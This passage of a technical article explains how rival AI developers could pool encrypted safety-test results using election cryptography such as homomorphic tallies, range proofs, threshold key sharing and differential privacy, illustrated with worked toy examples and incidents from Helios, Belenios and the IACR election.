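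Anyone can then raise each encrypted digit to the power of its place value and multiply the ten results to get A's encrypted count, so A cannot prove one number and submit another. The digits and their proofs take about 11.5 kilobytes. Newer range proofs, such as Bulletproofs, are shorter but harder to program, and five developers have little reason to save the space.

The computation these proofs require has been more of a problem in elections. Bulens, Giry and Pereira, in *Running mixnet-based elections with Helios*, describe two student elections with up to 259 candidates on a ballot. The proofs for each candidate were too much work for a web browser, so the organisers went back to shuffling and decrypting the ballots. The paper concludes that adding the encrypted votes is still preferable wherever it is feasible, because the shuffle took hours and was harder to organise.

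### What an outsider recomputes

The bulletin board has to be public and allow only additions, and Keeler and Smyth point out that it also has to stay available and show everyone the same version. Thousands of voters who rely on one web server can't easily check that it shows them all the same board. Five developers can each keep a complete copy and compare hashes before the trustees decrypt anything.

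An outsider with a copy of the encrypted entries and their proofs can check every proof and redo the multiplication, but cannot repeat the decryption without the private key.

The trustees can use the Chaum-Pedersen proof again to show that they decrypted the tally correctly. In the second round the combined entry was (9, 18), and the trustees said that the mask was 16. The public key, 8, is 2 raised to the power of the private key, 3, and the correct mask is 9 raised to the same power. The trustees prove that the two powers match without disclosing the private key. To announce a tally of 3 instead of 2, they would have to present 8 as the mask, but 8 is the fifth power of 9, so they could not complete the proof. If several trustees hold shares of the key, each publishes a part of the mask with a separate proof, so outsiders can see whose part is wrong.

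A verifier must also check that every posted value belongs to the group, which in the miniature version is the list of eleven values. Suppose E posts (18, 10) instead of (18, 13). Since 10 is −13 modulo 23, E has changed the sign of the second value. Raising −13 to an even power removes the sign, so the proof passes if the challenges are even. But the sign remains when the entries are multiplied, and the trustees get 19, which is not a power of 2 modulo 23. Nicholas Chang-Fong and Aleksander Essex found a weakness of this kind in Helios 2.0, as Keeler and Smyth recount, and version 3.1.4 added the missing checks.

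A full recount at Louvain took little computing time. The university's own program, written in C, could process 1,300 ballots a minute on an ordinary laptop, so one round's 4,000 ballots needed about three minutes. The election commission also had an outside company write a second program in Python. It was a hundred times slower, or about five hours for a round, and it confirmed the result. Adida and colleagues credit this audit with the quick acceptance of the very close first round. Two programs written by different people, in different languages and with different arithmetic libraries, are unlikely to share a mistake, so rival AI developers could each write their own program to check a pooled result.

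### Testing the machine that encrypts

None of these proofs protects a voter from her own computer. If she chooses "yes" and the software encrypts a 0, the proof is still valid because 0 is an allowed vote, and she can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1.

Josh Benaloh proposed letting voters test whether the software encrypts their votes correctly. The software encrypts the vote and displays a hash of the result, which commits it to that encrypted ballot. The voter then decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the software must reveal the random number it used, so she can repeat the encryption on another machine and compare the results. She then discards the challenged ballot and starts again. The software can't predict which ballots voters will challenge, so if it alters many votes, it will very likely be caught.

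Harvard and the École normale supérieure de Cachan hosted independent checking programs for this purpose at Louvain. Voters can also post challenged ballots publicly for others to check, according to *About the Helios System*, a guide from IACR, the professional association of cryptologists.

A developer that runs its own software hardly needs the challenge. Voters have to test a sample of ballots they don't cast, because a voter who knew the random number behind her real ballot could prove to a vote-buyer how she voted. A developer can keep the random number and recompute its real entry on a second machine before posting it. The number would still be a receipt that proves what the entry contains, so an investor or a government could press the developer to hand it over. A developer that wants to be able to refuse could delete the number after checking the entry.

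The bigger danger for developers is software that encrypts correctly but leaks the counts. If all five developers use the same program and its author can predict the "random" numbers, the author can remove every mask and read every count. Challenging the program would not reveal this, since the encryption is correct. Bulens and colleagues note that these audits generally guarantee correctness but do not protect privacy on a compromised machine. Each developer should therefore generate its own random numbers, and preferably write its own encryption program, which takes little code.

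### Copied entries

The proofs show that an entry is valid, but in Helios they didn't show who made it. In *Attacking and fixing Helios* (2011), Cortier and Smyth used this weakness to break the secrecy of a mock election. The attacker copies another voter's encrypted ballot and its proofs from the board and submits them as his own. He can't read the ballot, but its vote is counted twice, and the effect on the tally can reveal how the other voter voted.

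With three contributors, the attack always reveals the other two answers to the attacker. Let A's answer be a and B's be b, each 0 for no or 1 for yes. If C copies A's entry, the total is 2a + b. A total of 0 means that both answered no, 1 means that only B answered yes, 2 means that only A did, and 3 means that both did. If C had submitted its own answer, it would have learned only a + b, and it could not have told from a sum of 1 which of the two had said yes.

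Failure counts are slightly better protected, because many pairs of counts give the same 2a + b. If A has 12 failures and B has 30, the total is 54, which would also fit 20 and 14. But if the three later repeat the count with the same numbers, and C enters its own, C can work out A's count. C subtracts its own number from the new total to get 42, then subtracts 42 from 54 to get A's 12.

With five developers, two copiers are enough to learn a yes/no answer for certain. If D and E both copy A, the total is 3a + b + c, where c is C's answer. B and C can add at most 2, so a total of 3 or more means that A said yes. In the second round the total would be 4.

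Copied ballots are less likely to reveal someone's vote in a large electorate, but they still can. Cortier and Smyth took the example of the French town of Aulnay-sous-Bois, where 291 people were expected to vote at an average polling station. There, 19 copies of a ballot for a medium-sized party would raise its expected result by half, which they thought was noticeable enough to reveal how the victim had voted. They described their statistical model as rather naive. In the rural district of Toul, nine polling stations had fewer than 50 registered voters, and the smallest had eight.

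The operators of Helios thought the risk was low because attackers have to waste their own votes. But in *How Efficient are Replay Attacks against Vote Privacy?*, Mestel and Müller measured the loss of privacy using data from political elections in Estonia, Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that even a modest number of copied ballots can do significant damage. Wasting a vote is an even weaker deterrent for AI developers, since learning a rival's result may be worth more to them than contributing to an average.

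The obvious remedy is to reject repeated entries, but the check must also catch disguised copies. Cortier and Smyth found that an attacker could rearrange the encrypted options on a copied ballot, or add the group's order to the responses in its proofs, which changes how the proofs are written but still lets them pass. Both disguises leave recognisable pieces of the original, which software can look for.

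The alternative is to include the contributor's identity in the hash that produces the challenge. If E copied A's proof, a checker would compute the hash with E's name, get a different challenge and reject the entry. Cortier and Smyth preferred to reject repeats for Helios, because a machine that receives the voter's identity might be programmed to cheat only people who seem unlikely to audit it. Developers that run their own software don't have this problem, so they should include the identity in the hash.

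That also stops a trick that Mestel and Müller describe. A dishonest board operator tells A that its submission failed, A encrypts the same answer again, and the operator enters the first version under another name. A search for repeats would miss this because the two entries share no pieces. Adding the round's date and question to the hash prevents anyone from reusing an old entry in a later round that has the same key.

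*Adapting Helios for provable ballot privacy*, by Bernhard, Cortier and colleagues, proves that Helios keeps votes secret once it removes copied ballots, although the proof for its existing encryption needs non-standard assumptions. Keeler and Smyth reported in 2026 that the current release is still vulnerable and that a corrected version planned for 2012 never appeared.

### A hash that left out the entry

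Helios had a second flaw, in the way it computed challenges. *How Not to Prove Yourself*, by Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, distinguishes two forms of the Fiat-Shamir method. The strong form hashes both the commitment and the statement to be proved, which here is about a particular entry, while the weak form hashes only the commitment. Helios used the weak form, so a cheat could get the challenge first and choose the entry afterwards.

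The miniature group shows what goes wrong. To keep the example short, suppose E only has to prove that its entry hides a 0. E commits to (9, 12) instead of the honest (9, 16), and the hash of that pair happens to give the challenge 3. E now picks 1 as its response and looks for an entry (x, y) that passes the tests:

g^1 = 9 × x^3 and h^1 = 12 × y^3

The solution is x = 18 and y = 9, which gives the cheating entry (18, 9). This entry hides −2 but now comes with a valid-looking proof that it hides 0. With the strong form, E would have to choose the entry before computing the challenge, and any change to the entry would change the challenge.

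In a group of realistic size, E could not steer the hidden number to −2, because the number depends on the challenge and would be effectively random, with up to 77 digits. A single entry like that would still ruin the count, because the trustees could never find the exponent of the total. Keeler and Smyth explain that someone who also controls the private key can fix the hash first and then calculate a key to fit, and so get checkers to accept a ballot that counts as several votes.

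The repair is a small change to the code. Two related systems that shuffle ballots adopted it promptly after a warning in 2018, but Helios 3.1.4 still uses the weak form. *How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again* (Cortier, Gaudry and Yang, 2020) describes a gap in Belenios, a French system built on Helios, even though Belenios uses the strong form, which hashes the statement. To exploit the gap, an attacker would have to corrupt both the voting server and the trustees. That would be hard in a public election, but easier if the developers run the server and appoint the trustees themselves. The safest rule is to hash everything the proof depends on, including the public key and the description of the group.

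### How many people check

Several hundred thousand people have voted with Helios since 2009. The best record of how many checked their ballots comes from the Louvain election, where 5,000 of 25,000 eligible people registered and about 30% of those who voted looked up their ballot on the board during the day set aside for checking. If someone had altered ten ballots at random, the chance that none of those ten voters looked would have been about 3%, compared with 49% for two altered ballots.

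Seven people complained over the two rounds. Some had not voted and hoped to vote late, some were curious about the complaints system, and others had mixed up their receipts. Adida and colleagues had expected more trouble. They think signed receipts helped, because voters with a real complaint could prove it and the organisers could easily dismiss the rest.

Voters cast 4,488 and 3,951 electronic votes in the two student elections described by Bulens and colleagues. In a survey with 158 responses, 58% said they had checked that their ballot was on the board. People who answer a survey about an election are probably more conscientious than the average voter, so the true share may well be closer to Louvain's. Of those who checked, 89% did so immediately after voting and only 7% looked again later, when they could have noticed any tampering since their first check.

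Belenios has run hundreds of elections, mostly for universities and associations, and went through a certification campaign in France in 2024. It requires a digital signature on every ballot, so a dishonest server can't add ballots on behalf of people who didn't vote. With five named developers, an extra entry would be obvious, but signatures would still stop the server from submitting an entry in a developer's name.

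ElectionGuard's test in Fulton included a hand count of paper ballots, a safeguard that the other systems lack. The developers could not check their total this way without showing someone their individual results, so they would depend more heavily on the proofs. However, all five have the staff and the motive to check their own entries and everyone else's. Each company knows what it posted, so an altered entry would be less likely to escape notice than one among 4,000 voters' ballots.

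### Valid entries that are false

The proofs limit how much a dishonest developer can distort the total. When the developers reran the 1,000 test prompts in the second round, they had 110 failures in total, including D's 45. Without a range proof, D could enter −65 and bring the total down to zero. With one, D can only enter a number from 0 to 1,000, which keeps the total between 65 and 1,065. D can therefore still move the industry's failure rate from the true 2.2% to anywhere between 1.3% and 21.3%.

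These proofs are enough for an election, because no fact outside the ballot can make a vote wrong. But a failure count reports how a particular model answered 1,000 prompts, so it can be wrong. If D falsely enters 0, its ten encrypted digits are all valid and every outsider's recount agrees with the trustees' count, but the published rate of 1.3% is wrong.

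## Splitting the decryption key so that only the total is opened

Anyone who holds the whole private key can read every entry on the bulletin board. In the developers' second round, the private key was 3, and Developer A posted (4, 13). Working modulo 23, a key holder raises 4 to the third power to get 18, then divides 13 by 18 to get 2. This is 2^1, so A answered yes. The key holder can do this without anyone's permission and without leaving a trace on the board.

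*REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes how Estonia's internet voting system long kept a single decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for guarding keys. Anyone who extracts the key can decrypt every vote, and if the device fails, the result is lost. A backup protects against failure but is another copy that could be stolen. Five rival companies would also have to agree on who looks after the device, so splitting the key makes more sense.

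### A secret as a point on a line

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard way of splitting a secret. It works because two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. To share s = 3 so that any two of three trustees can use it, someone picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line f(x) = 3 + 5x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. The arithmetic is modulo 11, because exponents in the miniature group repeat every eleven steps. Trustee 1 receives f(1) = 8, Trustee 2 receives f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and Trustee 3 receives f(3) = 18, which becomes 7.

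Trustees 1 and 2 could recover the secret by extending the line back to zero, where its height is 2 × 8 − 2 = 14, or 3 modulo 11. Trustee 1 alone can't do this. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line joins that secret to the trustee's point, so the share is compatible with all of them and no amount of computing power would reveal which is correct. A threshold of three requires a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds require curves of higher degree.

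### Creating the key without a dealer

Whoever drew that line knows the private key. Torben Pedersen's method does away with this person. Each trustee draws its own line and sends the others one point each over a private channel:

| Trustee | Its own line | Point for Trustee 1 | Point for Trustee 2 | Point for Trustee 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 + 6x | 4 | 10 | 5 |
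| 3 | 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum, modulo 11 | 3 + 5x | 8 | 2 | 7 |

Each trustee adds up the points in its column and gets the same share as before, though nobody has seen the line 3 + 5x. To form the public key, each trustee publishes 2 raised to the power of its own secret, modulo 23. These values are 16, 6 and 2, and their product modulo 23 is the public key, 8.

A trustee could send out bad points, so each trustee also publishes 2 raised to its slope. Trustee 1 publishes 16 and 4. Trustee 2, which received the point 8, checks that 2^8 equals 16 × 4^2. Both leave a remainder of 3, so the point is genuine.

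A trustee can cheat more cleverly by publishing last. Suppose Trustee 3 sees the values 16 and 6 and then publishes 9 instead of 2. It chose 9 to make the product 13, which is 2^7, so it alone knows that the private key is 7. To prevent this, the trustees can each prove that they know the exponent behind the value they publish. In a group of realistic size, Trustee 3 could not give this proof for its 9.

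Checking the points also stops this cheat if enough trustees are honest. But Benaloh and colleagues show that when all three trustees must take part, two dishonest ones can make up points that pass the checks and take control of the key without the honest one noticing. An earlier security proof, which Belenios cites, does not account for this attack. Belenios happens to be safe because its trustees also prove that they know their final shares. Developers who want every trustee to take part in decryption would need their trustees to give the same kind of proof.

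### Opening the total in parts

The trustees never need to put the key together. The encrypted tally in the second round was (9, 18). Working modulo 23, Trustee 1 raises 9 to its share and publishes 9^8 = 13, and Trustee 2 publishes 9^2 = 12. Cryptographers call these values partial decryptions. The rule for extending the line was twice the first share minus the second. The shares are now exponents, so the rule becomes 13^2 / 12 = 8 / 12 = 16. This is the same mask that the whole key gives, so the tally is again 2.

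Each trustee also proves that it used its share correctly. Trustee 3 can be absent. If Trustee 2 were absent instead, Trustee 3 would publish 9^7 = 4, and a slightly different formula would again give 16.

The threshold sets how many trustees must cooperate, but any group that meets it can decrypt whatever it likes. If Trustees 1 and 2 apply their shares to A's entry, (4, 13), they get 9 and 16. Then 9^2 / 16 gives the mask, 18, and they can read A's yes without leaving any evidence.

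An organiser can also trick honest trustees. It might ask them to decrypt the product of all five entries and later the product of four, then subtract one total from the other to get the fifth answer. It could also multiply A's entry by a fresh encryption of 0, which makes the entry look new without changing the answer inside, and ask them to decrypt the result. Each trustee should therefore compute the product itself from the bulletin board, which takes very little effort with five entries, and refuse to decrypt anything else.

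Trustees in real elections rarely work so independently. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens acted as trustees for an ElectionGuard count, using devices and software that officials supplied. A fingerprint unlocked each device, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. At Louvain, outside experts helped the trustees generate keys on laptops without hard disks or network connections. Benaloh and colleagues point out that organisers have an incentive to keep copies of everyone's keys, since people will blame them if a trustee loses one.

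### The cryptologists who lost a key

IACR, the cryptologists' association, lost the results of its 2025 election because one of its trustees could not take part in decrypting them. Members voted through Helios from 17 October to 16 November to elect three directors and four officers. The three members of the election committee were the trustees, and decryption required all three so that no two of them could read votes or work out the result. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the association apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than a lost key.

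Two trustees uploaded their partial decryptions. The third, Moti Yung, a Google researcher who has helped design encrypted voting systems, had permanently lost his private key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). Nobody could read the result, though members could see on the public Helios page that one of the three uploads was missing.

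The association cancelled the vote and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him. IACR (2025) lists the presidency among the seven posts to be filled. The new rule let any two of the three trustees decrypt, and the association promised clearer written procedures for handling keys.

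Schneier (2025) reported the change in the security blog post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One reader asked whether two trustees could now collude, which they could. Another suggested five trustees with a threshold of three, and quoted Ben Adida, who created Helios, as telling the New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part, "even among the world's best cryptographers".

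Using five trustees is a good suggestion. For a fixed number of trustees, raising the threshold makes collusion harder but makes it more likely that lost keys will prevent decryption. Adding trustees can reduce both risks. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that each trustee has an independent 2% chance of losing its key.

| Trustees needed | How many must collude to open an entry | Lost keys the count can survive | Chance that nobody can open the total |
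|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.38% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 | 9.6% |

Losing a key would harm the developers much less than it harmed the cryptologists, because the developers would still have their counts on file and could quickly encrypt the same numbers under a new key. Rerunning an election means holding a new one, since voters may change their minds or not vote again. But the developers could not undo a leak, so they can reasonably set a higher threshold than election organizers can.

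Their bigger worry is a trustee that refuses to decrypt, because outsiders can't tell a refusal from a lost key. The last trustee to act can also see the result before refusing. Once Trustee 1 has published 13, Trustee 2 can work out its own value, 12, in private, learn that the tally is 2, and then announce that it has lost its key. Trustee 3 can still finish the count under a two-of-three rule, but nobody can if the rule requires all three trustees.

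### Who could hold the shares for AI developers

The proof of decryption stops trustees from misreporting a total. Outsiders still have to trust them to open a total even if it makes the industry look bad, and developers have to trust them to open only totals.

The five developers could be the trustees themselves, though this could hardly work in an election with thousands of voters. If all five must take part, nobody can open D's entry without D's help, so no developer has to trust anyone else with its secrets. But any developer could then block an embarrassing total, perhaps after seeing it. If only four are needed, D can no longer block the total alone, but its four rivals can together read its failure count.

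Government safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have less to gain from learning one company's failure count. But their governments might want to know it, and especially which developers answered yes to the question about dangerous capabilities. An institute may find it hard to refuse its own government, so two institutes under the same government offer little more protection than one. A government promoting its national AI industry might also prefer to leave a bad total unopened.

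Independent evaluators have a professional interest in publishing results, and four developers have already trusted METR with non-public information. However, evaluators depend on developers for access to models, so developers can pressure them. A small organisation may also find it harder to protect a key from a well-funded hacker.

A court could order any of these trustees to use its share or hand it over. A court that wants one developer's count could usually get it more simply by ordering that developer to produce it from its own files. Orders to trustees matter more when the developer is abroad and the trustees are not. Having trustees in several countries would make such orders less effective, as long as no one country has enough of them to reach the threshold.

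A mix of trustees works best if the rule distinguishes between the groups. The private key can be the sum of two parts. In the miniature group, 9 + 5 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. The five developers share the 9 so that any four of them can use it, while two institutes from different countries and an independent evaluator share the 5 so that any two of them can use it. D's rivals can't read its entry without help from two outsiders, and the outsiders can't read anything without four developers. No single trustee can block the total, though two developers together could. Switzerland already divides its election keys in a similar way between Swiss Post, the national postal company, and the cantons that hold the elections.

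Any of these trustees could work more independently than the volunteers in Idaho, because developers, institutes and evaluators all employ people who can write a short decryption program and run it on a machine they bought themselves. If every trustee runs the organiser's software instead, one hidden flaw could leak every share, whatever the threshold.

Benaloh and colleagues suggest replacing human trustees with secure enclaves, hardware-protected parts of a computer whose owner cannot read the data inside. Each enclave would hold one share of the key, record every decryption and then erase the share. The organiser would publish these records, signed by the chips, so outsiders could check that the enclaves had opened only the totals, which isn't possible with human trustees. Outsiders would still have to trust the chips, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from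 enclaves.

The enclaves could also refresh their shares regularly, in case someone is stealing them one at a time. Each enclave adds to its share the value at its own x of a new random line that passes through zero at x = 0. With the line 4x, the shares 8, 2 and 7 become 1, 10 and 8. The secret is still 3, but combining an old share with a new one no longer reveals it. More simply, the developers could create a new key for each round and delete all its shares once the total is out.

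### Keys that open only a sum

Google has developed a method in which the server that adds up the entries receives a key that decrypts only the sum. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes its use for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features. Google wants to know how accurate the service's classifiers are across many phones without seeing what is on any phone.

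The method uses lattice encryption, and each contributor has its own key. The earlier toy lattice scheme, modulo 1,000, illustrates the method if all contributors use the same public number, 205. Each contributor then needs to post only the second value of its entry.

| Developer | Secret key | Answer | Error | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 1 | 2 | 687 |
| B | 52 | 0 | −1 | 659 |
| C | 81 | 1 | 1 | 706 |
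| Sum | 170 | 2 | 2 | 52 |

The server adds the entries and gets 2,052, which is 52 modulo 1,000. It also learns the sum of the keys, 170, but not the individual keys. Multiplying 205 by 170 gives 850 modulo 1,000, and subtracting that from 52 gives 202 modulo 1,000, which rounds to 200, a total of 2. If the server tries the key 170 on A's entry alone, it gets 837, which is meaningless.

The server still needs a way to learn the sum of the keys. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same team, describes one and reports tests with a committee of 100 members. Each contributor encrypts its key for the committee and sends the encrypted key to the server with its entry. The server adds up the encrypted keys, and the committee decrypts only that sum. The committee members therefore act as trustees. If a majority of them collude with the server, they can decrypt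 one contributor's key and use it to read that contributor's entry.

The main advantage of the design is efficiency. The committee handles only the short keys, so its work doesn't grow with the length of the lists. A phone can upload a list of 100,000 numbers in a single message of less than 500 kilobytes and then go offline. Five developers with a few dozen numbers each don't need these savings. They might care more that a dishonest minority on the committee can stop the count but must decide whether to do so before seeing the result. The server's operator does see the result first, so the developers would still need to make sure that the operator publishes it.

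In the version for SafetyCore, small groups of phones take turns serving as the committee, and the server runs the protocol inside a secure enclave. Gascón and Raykova explain that the encryption protects each phone's data even if someone breaks into the enclave. The committee also helps add random noise to the total to make it harder to infer any one phone's data.

### Entries that stay public for decades

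Deleting the key shares stops the trustees from opening old entries, but it doesn't stop anyone who can break the encryption. Outsiders must be able to copy the public bulletin board to check the count, so adversaries can collect the encrypted entries without intercepting anything, and nobody can recall the copies later. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can.

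Voters may want their votes to stay secret for life, but a failure count probably matters for only a few years, until the developer has retired the model. An old "yes" could still embarrass a developer that had told the public something different at the time. Large quantum computers may well take longer than a few years to arrive. The US government's deadlines give a rough idea of how urgent it considers the problem. Its most important systems must switch to quantum-resistant key exchange by 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish the migration.

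The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 could shorten that period. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that attackers can exploit a flaw in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography without waiting for a quantum computer. If the report is right, the flaw doesn't directly threaten ElectionGuard, which uses ordinary remainders, but it is a reason not to save space by running ElGamal on elliptic curves. OpenAI notes that the weaknesses "have always existed", so data encrypted years ago is just as exposed as data encrypted today.

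AI developers have a particular reason to worry about this, because OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most likely contributors to a joint count. If the methods they are withholding worked against the encryption on the bulletin board, they could read their rivals' entries, while their rivals could not read theirs. Nothing public suggests that the methods do work against it. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that both companies plan to move their own systems to new cryptography by mid-2027, and their competitors would be unwise to accept anything weaker for the joint count.

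Lattice encryption is the obvious replacement, but the choice of lattice matters. Most practical schemes use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make entries smaller and arithmetic faster. Anthropic's theoretical quantum attack exploits that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the NIST standards. A quantum computer far smaller than that attack requires would break ElGamal and Paillier.

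CIRG explains that the attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured block, which the NIST standards set at 256 numbers. Schemes for encrypted addition often use a single block of several thousand numbers, commonly 4,096, so the attack might become a problem for them sooner. *Willow* relies on the same family of structured problems. The group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

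Unstructured lattices look like the safer choice for the developers. Anthropic found no better attack on them, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security. Unstructured lattices require larger entries and keys, but the extra size hardly matters with five developers, as it would for a company collecting data from millions of phones.

CIRG also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. For a tally, each developer could split its count into two random parts. Developer A might turn its 12 failures into 5,012 and −5,000, encrypt the first with Paillier and the second with a lattice scheme, and post both. The trustees would decrypt the two totals and add them. An attacker who broke only one scheme would see random numbers. But the range proofs would have to cover both schemes at once, which makes them harder to write and check.

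The developers could also post commitments on the public board instead of encrypted entries. With 2 and 3 as public bases in the miniature group, a developer commits to its answer m by posting 2^m × 3^r, where r is random. The value 18 could be a yes with r = 2 or a no with r = 9, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal the answer from the commitment. Each developer privately sends the trustees Shamir shares of m and r, and the trustees add up the shares and publish only the two totals. Outsiders can multiply the commitments and check that the product matches those totals. To learn any one answer, an attacker would need recordings of the private messages. A cheat could still falsify the total by finding the exponent that turns 2 into 3, but it would have to do so before the count closed, so a quantum computer built in 2040 couldn't change an earlier count.

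## What a published total gives away when there are few contributors

The total that the developers publish reveals some information about their individual counts, even if nobody breaks the encryption and every trustee follows the rules. In the second round, A had 12 failures, B had 30, C had 7, D had 45 and E had 16, for a total of 110. An outsider who sees only the 110 learns that no developer had more than 110 failures and that at least one had 22 or more. The developers learn more than outsiders because each already knows one of the five numbers.

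### Subtracting the numbers one knows

E subtracts its own 16 and learns that the other four had 94 failures between them, or 23.5 on average. D subtracts its 45 and gets 65, an average of about 16, so it learns that it did much worse than the average of its rivals. Many companies would welcome a private comparison like that, and the comparison doesn't tell D how any particular rival did.

Developers that share their counts with each other can subtract more than their own from the total. A, B and C together had 49 failures, so they can work out that D and E had 61 between them. If E joins them, the four subtract their 65 from 110 and get D's 45 exactly. They don't need a key or a trustee's help, and they leave no trace on the bulletin board. Any group of contributors can learn the combined total of everyone outside the group. In an election with 10,000 voters, 9,999 people would have to share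 their votes to learn the last person's vote, but here only four companies have to share their counts.

The four companies can expose D's count without conspiring. The average in the second round was 22 failures, and A, C and E all had fewer, so each has a reason to announce its count. Each can also prove it by releasing the random number behind its encrypted entry. Anyone can then work out that B and D had 75 failures between them, or 37.5 each on average. B's true count of 30 looks better than that, so B announces it too, which reveals that D had 45. The developers could promise one another to keep their own counts secret, but a safety project that forbids its members to publish safety results would be hard to defend in public.

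### When everyone gives the same answer

Yes/no answers are easier to work out from a published total than counts are. If five developers each answer yes or no, a total of 2 yeses fits ten combinations of answers. Totals of 1 and 4 each fit five combinations, and totals of 0 and 5 each fit only one, which reveals every developer's answer.

Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy call this problem the binomial pathology in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*. Their example is a survey in which 100 firms report what share of their computers have the latest security patch. If the average is 50%, nobody can say much about any one firm. If it is 0%, readers know that no firm has installed the patch on any of its computers, which makes all of them look bad.

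Unanimity is very unlikely among 100 firms that answer independently, but among five that each have an even chance of saying yes, it happens one time in sixteen. The developers' answers also won't be independent, because competing labs often reach similar capabilities within months of each other. If they are asked about a danger threshold, the tally could well stay at 0 for a long time, move between 1 and 4 for a few months, and then stay at 5. The tally would hide individual answers only during those few months, because a total of 0 or 5 reveals every developer's answer.

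Contributors can sometimes work out each other's answers even then. The tally in the second round was 2, and A and C had both said yes. If those two tell each other how they answered, they know that B, D and E all said no. If the tally had been 1, the only developer to say yes would have known everyone else's answer without talking to anybody.

Withholding a tally of 0 or 5 as a precaution would reveal that it was one of the two, and people who follow the industry could usually guess which. *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, a shorter companion paper by Clark, Garfinkel and claffy, makes the general point that refusing to publish a result reveals something about the data. The developers therefore have to decide, before anyone has seen a result, how to protect it.

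### Comparing two totals

Subtracting one published total from another can reveal a developer's number even when neither total does so alone. Suppose a sixth developer, F, joins the count a month after the second round. Nobody else repeats the test, and the total rises from 110 to 131, so F had 21 failures. If E had withdrawn instead, the total would have dropped to 94, and everyone would know that E had 16.

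Publishing an updated total is slightly safer. If only D retests and the total falls from 110 to 90, outsiders learn that D has 20 fewer failures than before, but not how many it has left. If D then announces its new count of 25, they can add the 20 and get its old count of 45. With yes/no answers, if only D retests and the tally changes, outsiders learn both its old answer and its new one. A rise from 2 to 3, for example, means that D's answer changed from no to yes.

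The same thing happens when two totals from one round overlap. If the five developers publish one total for all of them and another for the four American ones, the difference is the fifth developer's count. Weighting can also reveal a count. If the unweighted total is 110 and a second total that counts A three times is 134, the difference of 24 is twice A's count, so A's count is 12.

The developers can prevent most of this by tallying results only on fixed dates, having everyone run a fresh set of prompts each time, and publishing no totals for subgroups. Everyone's numbers would then change whenever the membership did. However, the figures couldn't be updated when an important new model comes out between rounds.

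Each published figure limits what the hidden numbers can be, and a computer can combine many such limits. The usual tool is a linear program, a method for finding the largest or smallest value that satisfies a list of constraints. Suppose the developers publish the total of 110 and also how many of them fall in each range: one with 0 to 10 failures, three with 11 to 30, and one with more than 30. From the total alone, B knows only that the highest count among its rivals is between 20 and 80. The ranges narrow that to between 31 and 58.

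Magrefty's 2024 MIT master's thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, used a linear program in this way against a working system. SCRAM is an MIT platform on which companies pool encrypted figures about their cybersecurity and their losses from attacks. It guarantees that nobody decrypts the pooled results without the participants' permission, but not that the results are harmless. Magrefty showed that SCRAM's totals reveal sensitive information about individual participants even though the encryption worked.

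### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy is the standard defence against this kind of inference. It adds random noise to the result before publication, so that nobody can be sure what any one contributor entered. A method is differentially private if changing one contributor's number changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and ε (epsilon) is a chosen parameter. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

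The most common recipe draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The formula for its scale is

noise scale = S / ε

where S, the sensitivity, is the largest effect that one contributor could have on the result. The noise is as big as its scale on average, and 95% of the time it is less than three times as big. As Clark and colleagues stress, S has to come from the range of numbers that contributors could enter, not from the ones they did enter. If the developers set S to 45 because that was the highest count, they would be publishing D's result.

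Clark and colleagues note that many people regard ε = 1 as strong protection. In their survey of 100 firms, one firm can move the average by at most one percentage point, so the noise has a scale of 0.01. An average of 50% would almost always come out between 47% and 53%, which is still useful. With five developers, the same ε gives much worse results:

| Published figure | True value | Largest effect of one contributor | Noise scale at ε = 1 | Where 95% of published values fall |
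|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, each entry up to 1,000 | 110 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −2,890 to 3,110 |
| Failures, each entry capped at 50 | 110 | 50 | 50 | −40 to 260 |
| Developers answering yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 5 |
| Yes votes among 10,000 voters | 5,200 | 1 | 1 | 5,197 to 5,203 |

The first row is useless because the noise is typically nine times as large as the total, and the published number of failures would be negative 45% of the time.

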